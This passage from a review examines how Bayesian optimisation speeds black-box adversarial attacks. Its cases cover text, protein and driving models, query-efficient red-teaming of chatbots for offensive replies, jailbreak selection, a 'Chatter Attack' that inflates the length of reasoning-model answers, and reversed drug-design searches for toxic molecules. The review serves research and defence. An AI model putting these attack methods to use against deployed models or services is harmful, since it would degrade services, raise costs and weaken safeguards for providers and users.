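| News, HowNet | 67.2% | 21.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 15.5% | 5,176 |
| Film reviews, WordNet | 97.6% | 4.5% | 1,672 | 99.6% | 4.1% | 449 |
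| Film reviews, HowNet | 100% | 3.8% | 113,343 | 100% | 3.3% | 352 |

The competing attacks in the two HowNet rows used particle swarm optimisation, an evolutionary method that needs very many queries. The greedy attacks in the other rows are a fairer comparison. In those rows, the Bayesian attack used between about a quarter and three fifths as many queries, succeeded more often and changed fewer words. Both attacks succeeded on 262 of the 500 news items in the first row. On these items, the Bayesian attack needed 154 queries on average and the greedy one 311, so the Bayesian attack's lower average in that row was not due only to failing less often.

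On short texts, the changes are often conspicuous. Changing 18% of the words means replacing more than one in six, and lists of synonyms don't account for context. In one published example, a classifier labels a favourable restaurant review negative after the attack changes the wording so that the food is "gorgeous" and the place "unpolluted". A person would still understand the review but might find the wording odd and question who wrote it. This matters little if the attacker only has to get past an automatic filter, but it matters much more if a moderator reads the text afterwards.

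The method also works on proteins because they are sequences too, of amino acids instead of words. Lee and colleagues attacked a classifier that predicts whether a protein is an enzyme and, at two finer levels, which type of enzyme it is. They allowed swaps only between amino acids that, according to published experiments, can usually replace each other with little effect on a protein's activity. The attack fooled the classifier on at least 99.8% of sequences at all three levels, using 231 to 293 queries and changing 2% to 3% of the amino acids. A greedy text attack adapted to proteins succeeded on 84% to 90% of sequences and needed about twice as many queries.

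The protein result is about the classifier's reliability. Nobody made the altered proteins, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do in a cell, and published averages don't guarantee that a particular swap is harmless to a particular protein. The paper's ethics statement, which covers only text, acknowledges that someone could misuse the attack against public text classification services and expresses hope that the research will help people build better defences.

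### Road scenes

Road-marking attacks suit Bayesian optimisation much better than image attacks do, because the search space is small and the tests are slow. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) showed that black lines painted on the road could make a simulated car leave its lane. They searched a grid of positions and angles for effective lines. In a follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) replaced the grid search with Bayesian optimisation and tested better objectives.

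The car drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Its driving model was end-to-end, so one neural network turned the camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. A single line needs two numbers to describe it, its position and its angle, while two parallel lines need three and two independent lines need four. In each test, the car drives past the lines, which takes 20 to 40 seconds.

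A grid search takes 375 tests for one line and 12,960 for two independent lines at the same resolution. Boloor and colleagues estimate that the larger grid would take around 45 days on one graphics processor, but at their own figure of 20 to 40 seconds a test, it would take three to six days. The Bayesian search used 1,000 tests, 400 of them random and 600 chosen by expected improvement, which would take 6 to 11 hours. It therefore saves a few days, and less for anyone who can run many simulations at once, as this group could.

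A crash would be a poor objective because it either happens or doesn't, so near misses would give the search no information. Boloor and colleagues compared three objectives that change gradually. The table shows how often the car ended up in the opposite lane during the 600 guided tests, and how often it crashed on the right turn.

| Objective | Left turn: opposite lane | Straight road: opposite lane | Right turn: opposite lane | Right turn: crash |
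|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1.0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Total change in steering, ignoring direction | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 95.2% |

The sum of steering angles misses swerves. If the car steers 0.3 to the right for two frames and then 0.3 to the left for two frames, the sum is zero, although the car may have left its lane in between. The driving model had learned to recover from disturbances, so on a straight road such corrections caused the optimiser to miss successful attacks when it used this sum. Adding up the sizes of the changes instead gives 1.2 in this example, but the attacker can then no longer choose which way the car veers.

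Once the search finds painted lines that cause a crash, it keeps testing similar ones, which raises these percentages. They therefore don't measure how dangerous a typical painted line is.

Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take the wrong route without crashing. They told the car to take the wrong route and recorded its steering, then searched for lines that made it steer the same way when told to take the correct route. The car drove straight on instead of turning right in 26% of tests, and instead of turning left in 24%. It turned right instead of driving straight on in 15%, but no line made it turn left instead. All the tests took place at a three-way junction, because the simulator had no four-way one.

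When the researchers examined which parts of the image most strongly activated the network, the painted lines stood out much as the kerb does on a left turn. The network apparently steered to avoid a nonexistent obstacle.

### How far simulated driving can be trusted

These experiments varied the weather but ran entirely in a simulator. The car used a single camera, with the simulator's laser scanner and depth sensor switched off, and the lines were perfect black strips on a clean surface. An attacker would also need a copy of the car's driving model, or something very close to it, to run 1,000 tests in private.

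Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, used more realistic conditions. They attacked four lane-detection networks, using recordings of real motorway driving and the steering software from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. As the simulated car drifted, their program warped the recorded images to show what its camera would have seen. One attack drew a line on the road and searched over its two end points and width with a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a variant of Bayesian optimisation that models where good and bad results tend to lie instead of predicting the result at each point.

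An attack succeeded if it pushed the car 0.735 metres in the chosen direction within 2.5 seconds, enough to touch the edge of a standard motorway lane. For each network, the table compares the attack success rate in driving with an ordinary accuracy score on still images that contain attack lines.

| Network | Accuracy on images with attack lines | Attack success in driving | Strayed from the human driver's path with no attack |
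|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% | 90% | 20% |
| SCNN | 72% | 58% | 30% |
| PolyLaneNet | 68% | 30% | 5% |
| UltraFast | 58% | 83% | 25% |

A car using the network with the best image score was the easiest to push out of its lane. The image score counts detected points within 20 pixels of the true line and does not measure how well the car stays centred. Detected lines can be 30 pixels off and still run parallel to the road. An attacker who optimised the image score could therefore find an attack with little effect on driving, and a manufacturer who relied on it could choose a network that is easier to attack.

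The last column shows that even with no attack, three of the four networks strayed more than 0.735 metres from the recorded human path in at least a fifth of cases. This was partly because the model of the car's motion was inaccurate and partly because the human drivers did not always keep to the centre. The success rates measured in simulation therefore can't be read as rates for real cars. However, Sato and Chen cite earlier work in which researchers misled a real car, a Tesla Model S, into the adjacent lane by putting small stickers on the road.

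### Finding varied failures in chatbots

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find faults before others do. A red team for a chatbot wants many different messages that make it give harmful replies. An ordinary optimiser tends to find one such message and then keep producing close variants of it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, dealt with this by changing the objective. For a message u, the search tries to maximise

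R(u) − λ S(u)

R(u) is a separate classifier's score, from −1 to 1, for how offensive the chatbot's reply is, and a positive score counts as a failure. S(u) uses overlapping phrases to measure how repetitive the collection of successful messages would become if u were added. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search to keep the collection varied. Only R(u) requires a query, so the Gaussian process models R(u) and the program subtracts the repetition term.

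Suppose that λ is 1 and that the surrogate predicts scores of 0.6 and 0.5 for two messages. If adding the first gives a repetition score of 0.55 and adding the second gives 0.40, subtracting the repetition scores leaves totals of 0.05 and 0.10. The search therefore favours the second message, although the reply to it will probably be less offensive.

The candidates come from a large pool of messages, taken from dialogue data sets or written by a language model. A pretrained network turns each message into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings, and the kernel compares these lists. A second version of the method also edits messages by replacing a few words. It uses one Gaussian process to pick a promising message to edit and another to pick the edit.

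Lee and colleagues attacked BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot with 3 billion parameters, with a limit of 20,000 queries and a pool of a million generated messages. Randomly chosen messages drew offensive replies 0.8% of the time. Searching the pool raised the rate to 10.3%, and searching with edits raised it to 39.1%, with slightly more varied failures. The best competing method, a language model trained to write provocative messages, reached 12.0% and first needed the chatbot's replies to all million messages in the pool.

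The method added much less when the pool already contained many abusive messages. Against Marv, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, the team used messages that people had written to provoke chatbots, with a budget of 5,000 queries. Simply sending the most offensive ones produced a failure 85.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the search. The gap was wider on Friend chat, a milder GPT-3.5 chatbot, where the rates were 40.8% and 52.5%, and the version with edits reached 64.2%.

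In a harder test, Lee and colleagues removed every message that their classifier labelled offensive and ran the search on BlenderBot again. The search found failures in 15.6% of queries on the generated pool and 21.2% on a pool of human small talk, compared with 5.4% and 7.8% for the best competing methods. This test is more useful to a developer because it finds failures that a filter on incoming messages would not catch, which the developer has to fix in the chatbot itself.

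The main weakness is that the classifier that scores the replies makes mistakes. A search for high scores will also find replies that the classifier wrongly labels offensive, so the reported failure rates may be too high. Lee and colleagues suggest raising the threshold or having people check some of the replies. Companies replaced these chatbots long ago, and the failures in the dialogue tests were offensive remarks, which are far less serious than help with a crime.

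A developer can use this method more freely than an attacker, because a company can send 20,000 provocative messages to its own model without being blocked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that someone could abuse the method to generate harmful content, but its emphasis on variety mostly helps the defender, who needs to find more than one failure. Related methods have been applied to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safety training. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) found that non-experts could use a bandit algorithm, a simpler kind of learning from trial and error, to choose effective jailbreaks from those already known.

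### Driving up the cost of answers

An attack on a language model can do harm by making its answers much longer, even if their content is harmless. This can raise the provider's costs, because the provider pays for the computing time behind each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces in one step. Long answers also occupy memory that other users' requests need, which can slow the service for everybody. Customers who pay by the token can face higher bills if their model reads a document that an attacker has tampered with.

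*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a short optimised string to ordinary questions to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reason for far longer than necessary. One version uses the model's gradients, and the black-box version uses Bayesian optimisation with the upper confidence bound. The black-box version's kernel compares strings by their token embeddings. After using the surrogate to choose each string, the attack tries random replacements nearby.

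Answer length varies from one attempt to the next, and measuring it requires a complete answer each time, so the search instead raises a proxy for length that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. An attacker would therefore need a service that reveals these probabilities, or a similar open model on which to prepare the string.

The table shows the average length of answers with and without the black-box attack.

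| Model | Task | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | School maths (GSM8K) | 424 | 7,847 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Harder maths (MATH-500) | 1,271 | 6,661 | 5.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | School maths | 253 | 1,183 | 4.7 |
| QwQ-32B | School maths | 991 | 3,150 | 3.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Multiple-choice maths (MathQA) | 3,956 | 4,812 | 1.2 |
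| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | School maths | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 |

The headline ratio of 18.5 comes from the smallest model on easy school maths questions. It partly reflects how short the normal answers are, since an answer that normally takes 400 tokens can grow by a much larger factor than one that already takes 4,000. The results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a current model with 1.6 trillion parameters, are the most relevant to real services. On Terminal-Bench, the attack lengthened that model's answers by a ratio of only 2.6, but this added about 9,300 tokens to the average answer, compared with 7,400 for the small model.

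On the smallest model, the Bayesian search produced much longer answers than random token swaps. On school maths, random swaps produced answers of 1,532 tokens, the search without the nearby replacements produced 5,216, and the full method produced 7,847. On gpt-oss-20b, the optimised string had almost no advantage over a plainly written request for exhaustive reasoning, so an attacker who only wants long answers can often use such a request instead. The plain request produced 1,055 tokens on school maths and the optimised string produced 1,183, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

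The effect on a whole service depends on how much of its traffic is hostile. If 10% of requests are hostile and produce answers 18.5 times as long as normal, total output rises to 2.75 times the normal level (0.9 + 0.1 × 18.5). If those answers are 3 times as long, it rises to 1.2 times the normal level.

Miao and colleagues tested the load on a small simulated service running the 7-billion-parameter model. When attack requests made up 10% of traffic, the average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and generation speed fell from 79 to 60 tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which no user would notice. With larger shares of attack traffic, the gradient-based version of the attack filled the server's memory and delayed ordinary requests. The test used a single graphics processor. A large provider has far more capacity, but it also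 pays for every wasted token.

In their impact statement, Miao and colleagues say that the attack could contribute to outages and waste energy. They promise to share their findings with affected organisations, and to withhold code for unattended large-scale abuse and prompts that someone could use directly as weapons. These commitments are more concrete than those in the earlier attack papers, several of which came with public code.

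## How much Bayesian optimisation itself adds

The dual-use argument assumes that Bayesian optimisation needs fewer queries than other methods, and that the number of queries needed is what stops some attackers. Both assumptions still need testing. Published query counts seem to strongly support the assumption that Bayesian optimisation needs fewer queries, but the attacks compared also differ in search space, starting point and stopping rule. Testing whether query counts stop attackers requires evidence about real attackers.

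### What a successful attack costs

Most attack papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which makes an attack that works only on easy inputs look more efficient than it is. *RayS* (2020), which introduced the hard-label attack of that name, gives an example from handwritten digits. An attack called OPT fooled the network on only 21% of the digits, using 3,261 queries on average, while its successor, Sign-OPT, fooled it on 63%, using 3,784. OPT's average is slightly lower but covers only the most vulnerable digits.

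A better measure includes the queries spent on failures. Suppose that a share p of attacks succeeds, that each success takes m queries on average, and that every failure uses the whole budget B. There are (1 − p)/p failures for each success, so

cost per success = m + B (1 − p) / p

With that experiment's budget of 10,000 queries, OPT used about 41,100 queries per success and Sign-OPT about 9,700. In *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking optimisers, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) calculate the same kind of figure by simulation. They draw recorded runs at random until one is a success, then add up the evaluations from all the runs drawn.

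The hard-label Bayesian attack on ResNet-50 by Shukla and colleagues succeeded on 67.5% of images, and its successes took an average of 46 queries. Sign-OPT succeeded on 10.3%, with an average of 660 queries. These averages exclude failed attempts. If each failure is counted at the full budget of 1,000 queries, the Bayesian attack used about 356 queries per attempt (0.675 × 46 + 0.325 × 1,000), or about 528 per success, and Sign-OPT used about 9,360 per success. This correction increases the Bayesian attack's advantage from 14-fold to 18-fold.

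It has the opposite effect in the same paper's l2 test with the tightest bound. The published averages are 64 queries for the Bayesian attack and 843 for Sign-OPT, a 13-fold difference. But the attacks succeeded on only 20.1% and 13.7% of images, respectively. Including the queries spent on failed attacks, they used about 4,040 and 7,120 queries per success, a ratio of 1.8.

All these figures depend on when the attacker gives up. If successes take 46 queries on average, at most 23% of them can take more than 200. An attacker who stopped the Bayesian attack at 200 queries would still fool at least 52% of the images and use no more than 185 queries per success, including those spent on failures. When *RayS* ran Sign-OPT against ResNet-50 with the same l-infinity bound but a budget of 10,000 queries, the success rate rose to 36%, and the number of queries per success more than doubled to about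 20,900.

Hansen and colleagues warn about this dependence on stopping rules and note that their method assumes the runs are comparable. But images differ widely in difficulty, and an attack that has failed on an image after 1,000 queries will probably fail with another 1,000 too. Queries per success is therefore the right measure for an attacker who can move on to another image, but not for one who must succeed on a particular image.

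An attacker who can give up on difficult images and try others may not need Bayesian optimisation. When Cheng and colleagues ran P-BO on Inception-v3 without its Gaussian process, transfer alone fooled at least roughly a fifth of the images within two queries. An attacker who stopped after two queries on each image would therefore need at most about 10 queries per success. The full attack makes that many random queries before it starts using its surrogate to choose them, though it eventually fools far more of the images.

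### Separating the optimiser from the search space

Shukla and colleagues tested how much the search space matters by keeping the same Bayesian optimiser and changing the directions it could search. With an l2 bound of 20 against ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 33% of images when it searched over 972 random directions and on 67% when it searched over 864 low-frequency waves.

They also gave Sign-OPT a low-frequency space. The table shows success rates with a budget of 1,000 queries.

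| Target | l2 bound | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT, low-frequency space | Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 20 | 22.8% | 34.8% | 39.9% |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 60.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 13.7% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 5 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 19.8% | 21.4% | 24.0% |

The new space closed 54% to 90% of the gap between Sign-OPT and the Bayesian attack at the looser bound, but almost none of it on two of the three networks at the tighter bound.

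Shukla and colleagues credit the remaining difference to Bayesian optimisation, but Sign-OPT also starts outside the bound, unlike the Bayesian attack. To isolate the surrogate's contribution, the paper would need a third method that draws random perturbations from the same space and within the same bound, and it doesn't include one.

Shukla and colleagues tried four acquisition functions, including the predicted mean alone, and report that the attack worked equally well with all of them. The hard-label objective is flat until the first success, so until then a rule that uses only the predicted mean chooses points more or less arbitrarily. If arbitrary choices work as well as expected improvement, the surrogate adds little. This is only weak evidence, though, because they give no figures for the comparison.

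Wan and colleagues did run the missing control for their graph attack, GRABNEL. The control also made one flip at a time but chose its flips at random. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Classifier and graphs | No attack | Random search | Random, one flip at a time | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network, proteins | 72% | 19% | 10% | 11% |
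| Graph convolutional network, collaborators | 80% | 67% | 50% | 35% |
| Graph U-Net, proteins | 79% | 75% | 67% | 59% |

On the easiest task, the whole improvement over random search comes from the one-flip procedure. On the other two tasks, about half comes from that procedure and the rest from the surrogate.

The surrogate also matters more when fewer flips are allowed. When Wan and colleagues cut the limit on the protein graphs to a tenth, accuracy fell to 26% under GRABNEL and 32% under the random control. At a thirtieth, the figures were 53% and 61%. On the digit graphs, both methods fooled the classifier every time, but GRABNEL needed 1.8 swaps on average and the random control 2.5. This pattern makes sense because almost any search will find an adversarial example if there are plenty of them.

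The evidence that the surrogate helps is strongest for image attacks in which the target returns scores. On Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues also tested RGF, which estimates gradients from random directions, in the smaller search space. RGF's success rate rose from 54.5% to 73.6%, a bigger gain than plain Bayesian optimisation made, but Bayesian optimisation reached 94.1% in the same space.

An attacker can search a smaller space and use a substitute model without a Gaussian process, so neither technique is specific to Bayesian optimisation. Among the hard-label attacks that *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) uses for comparison, three sample from a smaller space and several others rely on substitute models.

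### Simpler attacks

RayS is the most important alternative to Bayesian optimisation under hard-label access. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it only has to search over which values go up and which go down. It begins with one direction for the whole image, then tries reversing it in smaller and smaller blocks. It uses a single query to check whether each reversal could help, and drops those that can't. Apart from the query limit, there are no settings to tune.

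Against ResNet-50, with the same l-infinity bound that Shukla and colleagues used, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images in an average of 574 queries. Including failed attempts, which used the full budget of 10,000 queries, RayS needed about 594 queries per success, close to the Bayesian attack's 528. But the Bayesian attack failed on a third of images. It was probably still better for someone limited to 100 queries. At a limit of 1,000, the published averages don't show which attack was better, although half of RayS's successes came within 296 queries.

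When an attacker can see the model's scores, the natural comparison for Bayesian optimisation is Square Attack, which changes random squares and keeps the changes that help. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that choosing better edits made random search more than five times as efficient on ResNet-50, without a surrogate. Changing scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average, changing square blocks took 153, and changing each block by a constant amount in each colour took 73. The optimiser was the same in all three cases. In the same paper, Square Attack beat the 2019 Bayesian attack by Shukla, Willmott and colleagues within the first 200 queries, the range for which that attack was designed.

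A later test by Cheng and colleagues, using their own faster version of Bayesian optimisation, is more favourable to the method. The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 1,000 queries. The medians cover only successful attacks, and the formula above gives the queries per success.

| Target | Square Attack: success | Median queries | Cost per success | Plain Bayesian: success | Median queries | Cost per success |
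|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% | 17 | 117 | 97.8% | 85 | 155 |
| Inception-v3 | 76.8% | 100 | 496 | 89.2% | 105 | 290 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.0% | 74 | 596 | 77.5% | 140 | 509 |

Square Attack had the lower median query count on all three networks, but it failed more often on the two harder ones. It seems to succeed quickly on easy images and get stuck on others. Its use of squares also builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter together, which plain Bayesian optimisation in the full pixel space lacks. When the Bayesian attack searched a smaller space, its queries per success fell to about 120, 167 and 323. It then matched Square Attack on MobileNet-v2 and needed a half to a third as many queries per success on the other two networks.

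Bayesian optimisation saves queries against some targets, typically by a factor of two or three compared with a good simple attack. The savings of ten times or more come from comparisons with weaker attacks.

### When gradients are available

Bayesian optimisation is a poor choice when the attacker can get gradients. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) returns to the attack that paints shapes on a simulated road. Its method, GradOpt, records video of the car on a clean road and uses a formula to draw coloured rectangles into each frame. Both the formula and the neural network that steers the car have derivatives, so GradOpt can compute how to change each rectangle to disturb the steering most. It uses recordings from three slightly different paths to allow for the car correcting itself.

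GradOpt ran the simulator 61 times per scenario, all to record and calibrate the video, and took up to 2.5 hours. The Bayesian search ran it 1,000 times and took 7 to 25 hours. The table shows averages over 40 scenarios. Deviation measures how far the car strayed from its normal path, and the penalty adds up points for lane violations and collisions.

| Attack pattern | Numbers to set | Deviation: Bayesian | Deviation: GradOpt | Penalty: Bayesian | Penalty: GradOpt |
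|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| Two coloured rectangles | 14 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Five coloured rectangles | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

With four parameters to set, GradOpt and the Bayesian search caused similar deviations. Adding rectangles made GradOpt's attacks much stronger but hardly helped the Bayesian search, which used a standard method and had 1,000 tests to explore up to 35 parameters.

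GradOpt needs access to the steering network's internals, while the Bayesian search needs only observations of how the car drives, so the comparison isn't like-for-like. In practice the difference may be small, because private simulations already require a copy of the driving model, and anyone with a full copy can compute its gradients. Bayesian optimisation keeps its advantage if the attacker can run the model but can't inspect it, or if part of the system has no derivatives.

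### The cost of computing each query

The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries n, because fitting requires factorising the matrix K. If an attack refits its settings after every query, the total work grows with roughly the fourth power of n, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies it by about 10,000. The method therefore needs the least computation in short attacks, where saving queries also matters most.

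GRABNEL's linear regression avoids this growth, and Wan and colleagues found that it predicted about as well as a Gaussian process in most of their tests. GRABNEL still took about an hour per graph on the collaboration networks, but usually under a minute on the small film graphs. In the small cases, most of the time was spent converting candidate graphs between formats, which better code could speed up.

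Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on how slow or risky each query is. On Inception-v3, plain Bayesian optimisation used 290 queries per success and Square Attack used 496. If a query takes a tenth of a second and the Bayesian attack needs another second to choose it, the Bayesian attack takes about 319 seconds per success and Square Attack about 50. If each query instead risks losing an account, the attacker will prefer the Bayesian attack because it makes 206 fewer queries per success.

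### Whether real attackers optimise at all

There is little evidence about attackers outside research, and most of it suggests that they use simpler methods. Much of it concerns network intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic for signs of a break-in. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes a collaboration between industry and academia, led by Apruzzese, that summed up the general view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." The collaborators could not identify anyone who had used gradients to build a real-world attack.

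*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same view three years later. It explains that real attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients, that these systems were not designed for outsiders to query, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It considers blind changes the most practical attack because they require no queries and no knowledge of the model.

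Bayesian optimisation doesn't need the target's gradients, but it does need query access to attack a deployed system directly. An attacker who gets no outputs from the system has no results to fit a surrogate model to, however efficient the optimiser is.

Malware detection is more promising for an optimiser if the attacker can run the detector privately. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients might use fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random variants and observing the results. It assumes, rather than observes, that such an attacker tries random changes and keeps the best one. If the assumption is right, an attacker who adopted Bayesian optimisation would be replacing random search with a more complicated method.

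Catalogues of incidents also include cases that show an attack is possible but give little evidence of how often criminals use it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases described as real-world, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had carried out the attack without malice, occasionally against a production system, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

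This evidence doesn't prove that malicious optimisation is rare, because an operator may never notice a successful evasion, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. But the argument that Bayesian optimisation adds risk depends on there being attackers whom query limits would otherwise stop, and these sources don't identify any. Service logs would provide better evidence, for instance if they showed accounts that sent long runs of nearly identical inputs and gave up when the service blocked them.

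### Coding agents and the skill an attack requires

A better optimiser reduces the number of queries an attack needs, but it doesn't make the attack easier to build. Someone still has to supply the parts specific to the target and find out why the first version fails. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs, can do much of this work.

The optimisers that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for Li and colleagues provide some evidence on one part of the job, writing the code. The model had up to 100 attempts in each run, and received scores and error messages so that it could improve its code. It also started from a working template written by experts, and early attempts without one failed. Coding agents have improved greatly since that 2025 result, so a template is probably much less necessary now.

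Set-up may matter more than queries, as an invented example shows. Suppose a query costs a fifth of a cent and building an attack takes a skilled person two weeks, worth $4,000. At the costs per success on ResNet-50, switching from Sign-OPT to the Bayesian attack saves about $18 per image. An agent that cuts the set-up cost to $100 saves $3,900, as much as the better optimiser saves over about 220 images. The agent may also make the attack possible for someone who couldn't have built it at any price.

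If a service blocks accounts after 200 suspicious queries, a more efficient optimiser could determine whether the attack works, because even an agent that writes perfect code has only 200 queries per account. An agent can also implement RayS or Square Attack as readily as a Gaussian process, so it makes alternatives to Bayesian optimisation easier to use too.

Coding agents probably lower the skill barrier more than any new optimiser does, but this is inferred from costs. Li and colleagues measured performance on test functions and machine learning tasks, not attacks by beginners. A direct experiment would give beginners the same target, vary whether they had a coding agent and whether they had a Bayesian optimiser, and count how many succeeded.

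## Searching for harmful molecules and materials

In the attacks described so far, a failed test used up a query or a simulator run. Testing a new substance can mean making a sample and measuring it, so a search for a harmful one would depend on laboratory work as well as software.

### Reversing the objective

Suppose that a drug designer's program raises

b(x) − w h(x)

where b(x) is the benefit of candidate x, h(x) is its harm and w is a positive weight. If someone makes w negative, the program rewards harm instead of penalising it, and nothing else in the code has to change. Materials work the same way, since a search for a compound that stays stable in use could look for one that doesn't.

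In the worked example from the first section, after results of 1 and 1.4 at x = 0 and x = 1, the search chose x = 2 over x = −1 for the next test. To look for low values instead, the user changes the sign of every result. The predicted means change sign too, but the uncertainties stay the same. With κ = 2, the scores become 0.69 at x = 2 and 1.16 at x = −1, so the search now chooses x = −1.

Old results therefore remain usable after the reversal, but they are less helpful than they look. A search that was avoiding harm will have tested few harmful candidates, so its surrogate model is most uncertain about the region that the reversed search targets.

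### The 2022 demonstration

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules. A conference had asked their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people might misuse such software. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the company made a couple of changes to its machine-learning molecule generator, which then produced designs for deadly molecules in under six hours. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, puts the output at tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical weapons.

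King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a "computational proof". The exercise showed that ordinary drug-design software could generate and rank designs for toxic molecules with little effort. It did not establish that anyone could make the molecules or that they would be as toxic as predicted.

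The demonstration also provides very little evidence about Bayesian optimisation, which was not the main method. It produced tens of thousands of designs in under six hours, about one a second or faster, so scoring each one took very little time and a surrogate model would have saved little.

Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina's group later briefed the White House science office. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that any algorithm for lowering toxicity can be reversed to raise it, but said that practically everyone in computational drug design already knew this. He thought a weapon designed this way was very unlikely ever to pose more than a theoretical threat.

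### What a harmful project would need

To produce a harmful substance from a reversed objective, a project would need an optimiser, a reliable objective, and the means to make and test a candidate.

There are many optimisers, including some designed for molecules. In *Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs*, Maus, Moore and colleagues (2022) used an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that converts a molecule into a list of numbers and back, so that the optimiser can search over the numbers. Their method searched near the best molecule so far and adapted the autoencoder as it went, which let it reach objective values up to 22 times as high as those of earlier methods of this type.

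That is a large improvement, but it comes from computed benchmarks. Průšek and colleagues note that these benchmarks often allow hundreds or thousands of evaluations, whereas one round of laboratory work may cover only a few dozen candidates and take weeks. The molecule search by Grosnit and colleagues used 7,750 evaluations. Testing that many candidates in a laboratory, at 30 every two weeks, would take about ten years.

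A more realistic limit of 30 evaluations gives a sophisticated optimiser little data to learn from. Průšek and colleagues started every method with the same five molecules and let it choose 25 more. One of their 12 drug-design tasks required an exact structural pattern, and no method found a molecule that matched it. On the other 11, the Gaussian process led a search with no surrogate early on but had lost that lead by the end.

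A reliable objective is harder to get than an optimiser. Software that predicts toxicity is widely available, and some of it is good. The OPCW cites a system that averaged 87% accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test, while repeated animal tests agreed with one another only 81% of the time. This comparison is the best evidence that predictions could replace some measurements.

A model's average accuracy over many chemicals overstates its accuracy on the top-scoring candidates, because selecting high predictions also selects overestimates. Suppose that the true values of 1,000 candidates follow a standard normal distribution, and that each prediction adds an independent normal error with the same spread. The highest prediction will average about 4.6, but that candidate's true value will average only about 2.3. With a million candidates, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. Screening more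 candidates still finds better ones, but the gap between the predicted and true values grows from about 2.3 to 3.4.

The OPCW hopes to use model predictions to prepare for unfamiliar chemicals, but it wants specialist laboratories to validate the models against reference standards first. A harmful project would also need to validate its models, without those laboratories' help. Properties other than toxicity would matter too. Von Csefalvay notes that many drug candidates look promising in theory and then fail in trials, or prove impossible to make at a reasonable cost.

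Making a candidate has historically been the main obstacle. According to OPCW, it requires the practical knowledge that chemists gain from years of fixing failed reactions, as well as access to starting materials, specialised equipment and supply chains. When von Csefalvay wrote in 2022, no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible to make. Planning tools have since improved, and OPCW now says they save time and lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis. Anyone following a plan still needs the materials and equipment, and has to notice when a step goes wrong.

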